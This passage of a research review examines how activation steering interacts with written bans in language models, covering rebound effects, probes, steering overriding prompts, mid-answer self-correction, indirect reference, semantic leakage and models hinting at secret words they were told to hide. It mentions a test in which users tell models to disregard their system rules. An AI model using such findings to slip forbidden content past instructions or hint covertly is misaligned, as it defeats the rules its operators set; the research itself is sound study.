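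Rana suggests that a ban might work better if it avoided the forbidden word, for instance by ruling out all cities instead of naming Paris, but did not test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati's ban by description is close to such a test, and it left the drift practically unchanged, at 0.0115 instead of 0.012. Leaving out the name may stop the model from copying it, but the description still puts the subject in the input.

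### Rebound and the choice of baseline

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that bans backfire. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on about 5,000 prompts. In a typical prompt, they asked for a text about farm animals, forbade the word "sheep" and then added other material, such as a remark about cows and pigs. The added text, which was up to 1,024 tokens long, is their version of mental strain. It could be related to the subject, grammatical filler, or a repetition of earlier text.

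After the added text, they measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token, and defined the rebound as

Δ = log₂ p(word, after a given length of text) − average of log₂ p(word, after the longest texts)

where "the longest texts" are the top 5%. The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the probability. Eight of the nine models showed a clear rebound, which was largest soon after the ban and fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths. Related text generally produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, although in three of the nine models filler produced more in total than related text. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost none. Mann and colleagues suspect its training, which used a larger share of synthetic data.

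The problem is the formula's second term, the word's probability after a long text. Mann and colleagues treat this as the word's natural level, reasoning that the ban's effect has faded by then, but the effect of mentioning the word has faded too. A model is more likely to write "sheep" just after the word appears than a thousand tokens later, and would be even if the prompt had praised sheep instead of forbidding them. A positive Δ therefore shows that a recent mention raises the word's probability, but it can't show that the prohibition does.

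Rana's comparison and Ramnauth and Scassellati's are better for this purpose, because both include the same prompt without the ban. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares the ban with a passage of equal length that lacks it, but they report the nine models' rebounds relative to the long-text baseline. None of the three papers tests a prompt that mentions the word without asking for it or forbidding it. Such a prompt would separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of mentioning it.

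Mann and colleagues' results make the rebounds look larger than they would be in practice for two further reasons. Their measure counts a rise in a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million as a rebound of ten bits, though the model will still almost never write the word. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, so a ban on mentioning sheep affected them like any other sentence about sheep.

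The comparison with people doesn't hold up well either. In ironic process theory, mental strain brings back a thought that a person is trying to suppress. In these models, more text after the ban made the forbidden word less likely.

Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. A head is a small unit within the attention part of a layer, and this model has over a thousand. Heads in the early layers mostly made the forbidden word less likely, and a few in the middle layers made it more likely. Rana instead found that the decisive differences arose in the last six layers and that the largest push toward the word came from feed-forward networks. Both descriptions could be right, because the models and tasks differ, but there is no common account yet of how a ban fails.

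### What stays active inside the model

A banned concept can be nearly absent from a model's text and still be present in its activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for it with linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations and return a score between 0 and 1. They trained the probes to tell text about a concept from similar text without it. Averaged over the layers of Llama, the score was 0.14 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.55 when the prompt banned it by description, and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. The scores for the three prompts ranked in the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

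This order rules out the strong form of a white bear effect, at least in general. If suppression made a concept more active than anything else does, the score should have been highest under the ban. The one exception was at the last token of the prompt, in an early layer, where a direct ban scored 0.67 and a request to include the concept scored 0.37. But "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, while the request has other words after it, so the difference may only reflect how recently the name appeared.

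The averages have a related weakness, because they appear to include the tokens of the instruction, and we would expect activations at the words "white bear" to contain some trace of a white bear. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this by measuring only while the model was writing its answer. He told nine Claude models to copy out a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. Since the sentence was fixed, the models had no reason to mention aquariums in either case.

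For each token of the answer, Lindsey compared the activations a with the direction v for the concept, using the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity clearly rose when the model was told to think about aquariums. It was lower when the model was told not to, but usually still a little above the level for words the prompt had not mentioned. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word raised the similarity about as much as telling it to. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative statement, without any instruction, made much less difference.

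In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the test, the concept faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no influence on the next word. In the Claude 3 models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, which was used for the Golden Gate demo, the concept was still raised at the last layer. So even without steering, Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have kept a concept it was told to think about rather close to its output.

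Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, repeated the test with Gemma 3 27B and pictures. The model wrote "This is a photo of a" and the name of the pictured object while under instruction either to imagine a different object or not to think about that different object. In the second half of the network, the different object's direction was more active under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99% of 150 concepts. For unrelated objects, the share was 35 to 59%, close to chance. The gap also appears in open models with fewer than a billion parameters, which suggests a simple mechanism.

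The activity that remains under "don't think" may only encode the instruction, rather than a thought that the model failed to suppress. To follow a rule about aquariums, the model has to carry some information about what the rule covers, and its representation of "aquariums, not to be thought about" will resemble its representation of "aquariums", much as the phrases themselves do. This is hard to rule out because the baseline consists of words that were absent from the prompt. A better baseline would be the level for a word that the prompt mentions without any instruction attached.

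A difference in salience would also be enough to produce the measured gap between the two instructions, without the model deliberately controlling anything. "Think about aquariums" marks the word as more important for what follows than "Don't think about aquariums" does, so later steps in the computation attend to it more.

These readings lead to different predictions for a longer text. Removing the leftover activity from the activations should make the model break the ban more often if that activity only records the rule, and less often if it is the start of a mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and can't show whether the representation helps the model obey or merely accompanies obedience. Rana's swaps come closest to testing this, but they replaced everything the ban had changed in a layer at once, including the information that the word was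 forbidden.

### Whether a ban makes the word more likely

In all the studies, a ban leaves the forbidden concept represented in the model, less strongly than a request for it would but more strongly than no instruction about it. This holds for several families of models, for bans that name the concept and bans that only describe it, and for activations measured during an unrelated answer. We would expect the same of any system that has to read an instruction before following it, so a trace of the topic inside a steered model under a ban would not be a sign that the model was persisting with the topic.

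Whether banning a word makes the model more likely to say it is still disputed, but the stronger evidence suggests that it usually doesn't. Mann and colleagues found large rebounds, which would settle the matter if their baseline were sound. Rana's comparison with a prompt that lacked the ban is more trustworthy. In that comparison, the ban made likely words much less likely, barely changed unlikely words on average, and made the banned word more likely on a minority of questions. Ramnauth and Scassellati found a measurable drift in meaning, but its direction depends on the comparison.

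Rana's curve also gives a rough estimate for a steered model. If steering raised a word's probability from 1% to 90%, and the ban then worked as it does on a word that is naturally that likely, violations would rise from 5% to 39%. The estimate comes from one small model and one-word answers, and steering may interfere with the ban in ways that an ordinary preference doesn't. Still, a steered model that named its topic in two out of five answers would break the ban no more often than Qwen does with "Paris".

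## When steering and an instruction pull in opposite directions

Rana's curve gave a rough estimate for a steered model under a ban, on the assumption that steering acts like an ordinary preference. Several groups have tested such conflicts directly by steering a model one way and prompting it the other. Whether the model follows the steering or the prompt depends largely on how strong the steering is, and a fairly small change in strength can reverse the outcome.

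### Adding steering and evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives the most exact account of how the two combine. It starts from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor that measures how well the evidence fits it. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + weight of the evidence

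Steering changes the first term on the right, and the prompt supplies the second. To see why steering might act this way, suppose that the log-odds of a concept are a weighted sum of the activations, w·h plus a constant. Adding m times the direction v to h raises this sum by m(w·v), and the prompt makes no difference to the amount. Steering of strength m therefore adds a fixed quantity, am. The prompts in this study contained examples of the behavior, and later examples counted for less than earlier ones. N examples add γN^s, where s lies between 0 and 1. Together these give

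log[p / (1 − p)] = b + am + γN^s

where p is the probability that the model shows the behavior, and b is its log-odds with neither steering nor examples. The behavior becomes more likely than not when the right-hand side passes zero, which happens at

N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/s)

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, an unsteered model switches after 16 examples. It switches after 4 if steering adds 2 to the log-odds, and after 36 if steering subtracts 2.

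To test the formula, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers typical of, for instance, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, while steering pushed the model toward or away from the same persona. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for switch points. The formula did about as well for Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, except for Qwen's switch points (0.91). It did somewhat worse (0.87) for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

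These correlations describe averages over 100 prompts, so individual answers are less predictable. The formula also holds only for moderate steering. At high strengths, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 50% even after 128 examples, so neither the steering nor the prompt still controlled the answer.

None of the prompts contained an instruction. The simplest way to add a ban is to subtract a fixed amount from the log-odds. The next table shows the result with invented numbers, assuming that an unsteered model would mention the topic once in a thousand answers and that the ban subtracts 4.

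| Added by steering | Chance of a mention, no ban | Chance of a mention, ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 52% | 2% |
| 9 | 89% | 13% |
| 11 | 98% | 52% |
| 13 | 99.8% | 89% |

The same ban looks nearly perfect in the second row and nearly useless in the last. Two people who steered the same model at slightly different strengths could honestly report opposite results. A single demonstration such as Golden Gate Claude shows the result at only one strength.

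A real ban probably doesn't subtract a fixed amount. The curve Rana fitted to semantic pressure implies a loss of about 1.6 for a word with a 50% chance of appearing and 2.7 for one with a 90% chance. The sum also fits Anthropic's way of steering less well, because setting a feature to a fixed value erases whatever the ban had done to that feature in earlier layers. The formula also describes a single choice between "yes" and "no", while a chatbot writing a long answer has many chances to bring up its topic. If each sentence had a 5% chance of mentioning the bridge, independently of the others, 64% of twenty-sentence answers would mention it.

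### Code models asked for the other library

In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) set steering against a plain request. They used one pair of programming languages, Python and C++, and four pairs of libraries (collections of ready-made code), such as NumPy for calculations on ordinary processors and CuPy for similar calculations on graphics chips. They made each steering vector from contrasting prompts for the two sides of a pair and added it at every token, in the layer where it had worked best on a separate set of prompts. A second model then judged which side of the pair the resulting code used.

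Rahman and colleagues tested three models, all of which defaulted to common choices such as Python and NumPy under neutral prompts. They then asked for one option in a pair while steering toward the other. Steering often overrode the request, most reliably when it pushed toward Python, NumPy, the C++ standard library, or the machine-learning libraries PyTorch or TensorFlow. It was weaker and less consistent toward rarer targets such as CuPy and Boost, a C++ library. Steering had the strongest but also the most uneven effect on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and a more moderate effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

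The additive formula would predict this pattern. A common library starts with higher log-odds, so steering of a given strength can be enough to make a model use NumPy despite a contrary request, but not enough to make it use CuPy. However, the vectors for rare libraries may be worse, since the models have seen less code that uses them. Rahman and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. If the starting odds matter, getting a model to mention a landmark in a soup recipe should take much stronger steering than getting it to use either library.

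Unlike a ban on PyTorch, a request for TensorFlow specifies what the model should write. That should make the request easier to follow, yet steering still overrode it. The experiment also leaves no room for indirection, because the judge had to choose one of two labels and an allusion to NumPy would serve little purpose in a program that avoids it.

### Written bans against steering vectors

*AxBench*, the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, tests how well a method can work a concept into answers to unrelated requests. A judge model gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

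When nothing opposes it, a prompt usually does this better than steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 1.547 for prompting Gemma 3 27B and 1.269 for the best steering vector. Features from sparse autoencoders, the kind used for Golden Gate Claude, did far worse on the benchmark. They scored 0.191 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for a prompt.

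Prompts lose this advantage when another prompt tells the model to ignore them. Wu and colleagues tried to stop models from doing 20 simple things, such as including a telephone number, while the user told the model to disregard any such rule. In Gemma 3 27B, a rule in the system prompt scored 0.275 for suppression, while steering away from the behavior scored 0.734. The written rule had done better in the smaller Gemma 2 9B (0.561). Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore its instructions. When the user asked for a concept without telling the model to ignore the rule, a written ban suppressed the concept better than steering did (1.258 versus 1.031 in the 27B model).

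Those tests steer a model away from something the user wants. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, steering models toward 50 concepts that the prompt banned. This is closer to Golden Gate Claude under a ban. They used GPT-4o mini to write the bans into ordinary requests. For example, a request for the best places in the United States to visit in November also banned any reference to nighttime. The table gives the overall *AxBench* scores for vectors trained to favor answers with the concept over answers without it.

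| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, no ban | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Steering, ban | 0.737 | 0.847 | 0.925 |
| Steering at 80% strength, ban | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.716 |
| Steering at 50% strength, ban | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.141 |
| Prompt asking for the concept, no ban | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Same prompt, ban | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

At full steering strength, the ban lowered the steering score by only about 5%. The scores without a ban come from a larger set of concepts, so small differences mean little, but the ban clearly failed. At half strength, almost none of the steered concept remained under the ban. This drop is about as steep as the additive formula predicts. Part of it may be unrelated to the ban, because weaker steering produces less of the concept even without one, and Bao and colleagues give no score for half-strength steering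 alone.

Steering at full strength also badly damaged the models' performance. Bao and colleagues gave them a short version of a school mathematics test. Qwen2.5 32B got 97% of the answers right without steering, 77.6% at half strength, 25.9% at 80% strength, and 6.9% at full strength. Some of the failures were in format, such as writing a program to compute the answer instead of giving the number. Still, a model that can no longer finish a sum has probably lost some of its ability to follow any instruction, including a ban. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw similar damage when they steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors. The relevance of its answers averaged 44 out of 100 under steering and about 80 under prompting.

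Even when steering leaves most of a model's competence intact, the model can still bring up a forbidden concept quite often. Bao and colleagues also trained vectors that act only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, not while the model writes. In Qwen2.5 32B, these vectors scored 0.775 under a ban and 1.102 without one, and the model still got 79% on the mathematics test.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

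The scores above describe whole answers, but a model can also go off topic and then correct itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in five open models. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation, and strengthened an unrelated feature at every token of the answer. For each feature, they looked for a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic, compared with around 90 for unsteered answers. A judge model counted a new attempt only when the steered model openly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

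When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. In the 70B model, steering vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of sparse-autoencoder features gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

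In one example, the model had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. Such recoveries were most common at strengths just below the one McKenzie and colleagues had aimed for. With weaker steering the model had little to correct, and with stronger steering it repeated itself.

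Telling Llama 3.3 70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share that restarted and improved from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, and the first attempts were about as bad as before. The instruction therefore made the model more likely to abandon what it had written, but did little to keep the steered topic out of the answer. Under a topic ban, this recovery comes too late, because the model has already broken the ban when it restarts.

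Two of the other instructions that McKenzie and colleagues tried come close to a topic ban. They told the model that a named topic was distracting or steering it and that it should ignore that topic. In Llama 3.3 70B, every instruction worked better than none, but these two worked less well than the general advice to get back on track. "Ignore it" is a weaker demand than "do not mention or allude to it". The judge also scored only how well the model answered the question, and did not record whether it referred to the steered topic by name or by description.

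### What the recoveries depend on

A steered model that stops and says it has gone wrong may have detected the interference, or it may simply be reacting to its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second, simpler explanation by giving an unsteered copy of the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers as the start of its own answer and letting it continue. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of answers to the same questions. The steered model's rate is lower here than the 7.4% above because the comparison required long off-topic passages, which excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early.

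The model can therefore restart just from reading the text, without detecting the steering. Steering seems to make restarts rarer. It also makes them less effective, since about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

This leaves the question of how a steered model can stay on topic after a successful restart, when the steering is still pushing at every token. One possibility is that the first few relevant sentences make further relevant sentences more likely, as they would in any text. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries by comparing the relevance of three kinds of text:

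| Text that the judge scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no prepared opening | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of a relevant opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction, under steering | 54.5 |

The prepared opening, which was as long as the text that followed the correction, raised the score by about 22 points. The model's own recovery was about 46 points above the baseline, so recent relevant text can account for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the rest. An explicit correction may be a stronger cue than an ordinary relevant passage, or self-correction may engage some further process in the model. The model might also use the disturbance in its activations as a sign of which topic to avoid.

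Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 cases were recoveries, so the text in the last row comes from answers that had already turned out well. The continuations in the second row were not filtered this way, and some presumably failed for reasons that would have kept them out of the last row. A fairer comparison would include every restart, successful or not. Without that comparison, the 24-point gap between the two rows is an upper estimate of what needs a special explanation.

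McKenzie and colleagues also found some evidence inside the model, where the activity of 26 features differed between answers that matched their question and answers shuffled to the wrong question. Switching these features off during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off 26 comparable features chosen at random did not reduce them. The 26 features thus contribute to restarts, but they don't seem to be a dedicated mechanism for detecting off-topic answers, since about half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and most restarts still occurred without them.

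McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which a writer strays, admits it and returns to the question. The more of these examples the model saw, the more often it restarted its answer when steered, but its restarts succeeded no more often than before. So a phrase like "wait, that's not right" can be little more than a learned habit of writing, which is a reason to be cautious about similar remarks from Golden Gate Claude.

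Even successful recoveries keep traces of the steering. The 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. The corrected explanation of probability also contained a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about the bending of light. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the steering, although a law of optics has no obvious connection with body positions. Clearer remnants would matter when the model is forbidden to mention the topic, because a recovered answer that still contains a few associations with it could easily be mistaken for a hint.

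### The test that is still missing

We know of no published experiment that forbids a steered model to mention its topic and then counts direct and indirect mentions separately, so we don't know how often such a model names the topic, drops it or refers to it indirectly. The experiments above address parts of this question.

Bao and colleagues' test is the closest, since it combines steering with a written ban on the same concept. Sufficiently strong steering brings the forbidden concept back, but the score doesn't show whether an answer named the concept, such as a landmark, or only described it. Many of the concepts also have no name to avoid. For example, a model can express "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects" only through many different words.

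Their vectors may also favor indirection, with or without a ban, because of their training data. They were trained on sample answers in which GPT-4o mini had worked a concept into an unrelated reply. The sample for the biochemical concept answers a question about the colors of Christmas by likening them to pigments in a biochemical pathway. A vector trained on such samples may carry a tendency to make analogies along with the concept. If a model steered this way wrote an analogy under a ban, the training samples would be an obvious explanation. That explanation doesn't apply to a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

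The similarity score that Ramnauth and Scassellati used could fill part of the gap, since it would register cutting boards and chopping in a description of a kitchen that leaves out knives. But they didn't steer their models, and the score measures how close a text is to a topic in meaning, not whether it refers to the topic. A page about fog and ferries could score higher than a short, unmistakable description of the bridge.

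The remaining studies bear on whether steering or the instruction prevails, rather than on how the weaker one still affects the output. Rahman and colleagues show that steering can override an explicit request, and McKenzie and colleagues show that a model sometimes returns to the question while still being steered. *Belief Dynamics* predicts when one of two answers will overtake the other. Under a ban there are at least three outcomes to predict, because a model that has become less likely to mention the topic may either describe it without naming it or leave it out.

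## How indirection can arise without a goal

A ban on naming the topic can lead a steered model to describe it instead, even if the model has no goal of evading the ban. The probability that the name loses has to go to other continuations, and steering has already made some of those more likely because they are related to the topic.

Salience bias is a raised probability of the topic and everything associated with it, whether or not producing them achieves anything. To make this exact, suppose that a model can continue a text in several ways and that continuation i has the score

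sᵢ = zᵢ + αrᵢ − bᵢ

Here zᵢ is the score of continuation i with neither steering nor a ban, α is the steering strength, rᵢ measures how much the steered direction favors that continuation, and bᵢ is the amount the ban subtracts. This is the additive log-odds model extended to more than two outcomes. Under salience bias, rᵢ is larger for continuations more closely associated with the topic and does not depend on what the ban forbids. If forbidding the name made rᵢ larger for descriptions, salience bias would not be the whole explanation.

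### A worked example

Suppose that a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge is about to write a sentence and has only four options. It can name the bridge, describe it uniquely, write something associated with it such as fog over a bay, or write something neutral. In this invented example, a word ban subtracts 8 from the name's score and changes nothing else. A topic ban also subtracts 2 from the description's score. The formula that turns token scores into probabilities then gives these results:

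| Continuation | Score without steering | Added by steering | No steering, no ban | Steering, no ban | Steering, word ban | Steering, topic ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | −4 | 6 | 1.7% | 75.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unique description | −5 | 4 | 0.6% | 3.8% | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| Association | −3 | 3 | 4.6% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 48.7% |
| Neutral text | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 10.2% | 42.2% | 48.7% |

The word ban makes the description four times as likely without changing its score. The ban removes nearly all of the name's 75.7% probability, which the other three options share in proportion to the probabilities they already had. *(G)I-DLE* (2025), which proposes a different way to block tokens, gives the rule for a complete block: each permitted option's probability is divided by Z, the total probability of all permitted options. Here Z is 0.243, so each probability is multiplied by about 4.1.

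In the unsteered model, banning the name frees only 1.7% of the probability, so the description stays at 0.6%. The steered model therefore describes the bridge about 24 times as often under the same ban. This difference comes entirely from arithmetic, but it meets the earlier definition of circumvention.

The topic ban lowers the probability of the description to 2.4%, which is still 28 times its probability in an unsteered model under the same ban (0.09%). Associations rise to nearly half of all sentences, since the ban doesn't cover them. Someone who knew about the steering would find plenty of fog in these answers and might well read it as a hint.

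### The odds that should not change

While the probabilities change a lot, some of the odds don't change at all. The log-odds between two continuations are the difference between their scores:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) + α(rᵢ − rⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)

If the ban affects neither continuation, the last term is zero and the ban does not change the odds. In the example, the model writes 2.7 associations for every description before and after the word ban.

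A goal should change these odds. When a café runs out of coffee, customers who came for caffeine mostly switch to tea, so tea sales grow by a larger proportion than lemonade sales. If customers had no such aim and picked drinks by general popularity, both would grow by the same proportion. Similarly, a model with the goal of conveying which bridge it means should respond to a ban on the name by favoring descriptions over associations such as fog, which don't identify the bridge. If the ban raised the description's score by 2, for instance, descriptions would make up 57.6% of sentences instead of 15.5%, and there would be 2.7 descriptions for every association.

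More indirect reference under a ban is therefore what both explanations predict. They differ on whether recognisable references gain more than vague ones.

### Where the example is too simple

A real model chooses tokens one at a time, not whole sentences, and this alone can change the odds. Ideally, according to *AdapTrack* (2025), a constraint should leave the odds between any two permitted complete texts unchanged. A decoding block doesn't generally do this, because it checks only the next token. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains, preserving the odds would require weighting each token by the chance that a permitted text follows from it.

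*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model is equally likely to write any of 17 permitted strings, only one of which, 00000, begins with 0. That string should come up one time in 17. With token-by-token blocking, it comes up half the time, because the model still starts with 0 half the time and the block then allows only more zeros.

The same thing could produce a convincing euphemism. Suppose that half of a steered model's sentences begin with "the Golden", and that the next word is "Gate" 99% of the time and "crossing" 1% of the time. Another 5% of sentences say "the orange bridge". Blocking "Gate" raises "the Golden crossing" from 0.5% to 50% and leaves "the orange bridge" at 5%. The model writes "the Golden crossing" because it had started on the usual name before the block took effect, but the phrase looks like a deliberate euphemism. *The Hidden Cost of Structured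 Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds that a forced, improbable token also affects everything after it, since the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written.

A written ban is in the input from the start, so it can also make "Golden" less likely. But if the ban mostly acts at the last moment, it will have some of the same effect as a block. The prediction of unchanged odds is most likely to hold for references that share no opening words with the banned name.

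The formula also adds steering and the ban as separate amounts, but a real network passes both through many layers that can alter one in response to the other. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the internal trace of a banned concept varied considerably with depth. At the last token of the prompt, it peaked within roughly the first four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then faded, while the trace of a requested concept stayed high. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the trace of a concept banned by description, averaged over all tokens, was weaker in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. How a ban interacts with steering may therefore depend on which layer researchers steer.

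The prediction holds despite some of this, because it doesn't require the ban to subtract any particular amount from the name. It fails if the ban changes how strongly steering acts on the other options. Suppose the ban halves the effect of steering on everything. Steering had added more to the description than to the association, so the description loses more, and the model writes 4.5 associations per description instead of 2.7. A goal would change this ratio in the opposite direction.

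A ban may also spill over to related words. If a ban on the bridge's name also lowered the description's score by 1, descriptions would make up 6.3% of sentences instead of 15.5%. Because this spill-over makes descriptions less common, it can hide the effect of a goal but can't be mistaken for it. The drift toward a banned concept in unsteered models is a bigger problem, because it could raise descriptions relative to associations, as a goal would. Testing an unsteered model under the same ban shows how much of the change to discount.

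Finally, the model's earlier text is part of its input, so one reference makes another more likely. Suppose that each sentence of a ten-sentence answer has a 5% chance of referring to the bridge until the first reference, and a 30% chance after it. About 60% of answers never refer to the bridge, the same share as if the chance stayed at 5%. But the other 40% contain 2.5 references each on average, compared with 1.25 if the chance stayed at 5%. A reader who saw only those answers could easily conclude that the model was determined to return to the subject.

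### Semantic leakage

If salience is enough to produce indirect reference, it should also do so when the model has no reason to refer to the topic. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in ordinary models and calls it semantic leakage. When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it made him a school bus driver. In another example, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favorite food. The literal meaning of an idiom could also leak. When a prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed home a day later because of an injury, the model made it an ankle injury.

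Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts, each with a control that left out the koalas or the color. They checked which completion was closer in meaning to the extra word. Without leakage, the completion of the full prompt should be closer in half of the comparisons. Across 13 models and three measures of similarity, it was closer in 61% to 86%. These figures measure how often it was closer, not by how much. Versions of Llama trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than those without that training.

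These models may have mentioned related things to make the story coherent. A writer who says that a man likes yellow usually has a reason, so a yellow bus would fit the story. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine of their models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the sentences were about one person. Leakage therefore doesn't require a profile of a single character. A reader might still expect two adjacent sentences to be related, but writing a coherent story is a different goal from communicating "koala".

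Chen and colleagues also measured leakage in log-odds, the same units as the scores above. They gave four models a sentence about "someone" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. When the person dealt with something stereotypically female or male, for example by shopping at a cosmetics store, the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun rose by 0.81 on average. When the person merely walked past, so that the thing was in the scene but not relevant to the person, the log-odds still rose by 0.66, which nearly doubles the odds.

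### Secrets that models were told to keep

None of those prompts contained a ban. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven large models a secret word, such as "violin", and told them not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it in any way. The models then wrote a short story on any subject. No story contained the secret word, but one written with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument with a bow.

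To measure such leaks, Holtzman and West showed a model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. For stories by Llama 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, the model chose correctly 78 to 79% of the time. In a harder test, the reader had to name the secret from the story alone, within 20 guesses, and succeeded in 45 of 210 cases. The reader was normally the model that had written the story, but a different model could also use the clues. Opus did better with DeepSeek's stories than DeepSeek did (87% against 78%).

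Several of the results fit salience better than the idea that the model included a stringed instrument as a deliberate hint. Short jokes revealed none of the secrets. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, though a model with the goal of hinting at a violin could have told a joke about one. The softmax formula explains the difference between jokes and stories. If two settings for a story are equally likely, adding 3 to the score of one raises its probability from 50% to 95%. If a stock joke's score is 10 higher than a violin joke's, the same addition raises the probability of the violin joke only from 0.005% to 0.09%. Stories involve many choices between options that are about equally likely, such as the hero's job or the objects in a room, so a salient word can easily affect them.

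Leakage also followed whatever else the prompt emphasized. Holtzman and West told the models to focus on a second word, a decoy, instead of the secret, and not to mention the decoy either. Readers could then no longer match Llama 4's stories to the secret (51%), but they could match them to the decoy (71%). Other models showed a weaker effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception.

Leakage also varied with model size. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) started from the idea that small models might leak less because they capture fewer associations. In Holtzman and West's experiment, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no measurable leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter version's stories revealed the secret in 84% of comparisons. More leakage in a more capable model is therefore not by itself a sign of intent.

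The simple formula fits less well when the instruction is stronger. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid all themes and imagery associated with the secret, readers could name it in only 2 of 210 cases. In the two-story test, however, readers of six models' stories did worse than chance, because those stories resembled the secret *less* than an unrelated story did. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and driving at over ninety. If the ban only made related text less likely, such a story would be no more likely than any other unrelated one, so the instruction seems to have also made the opposite of the secret more likely.

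The same condition shows how easily a reader can find a hidden topic that isn't there. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those with the secrets "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room, so a reader who guessed "lighthouse" from the setting of any of these stories would have been wrong.

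### People who give away what they are hiding

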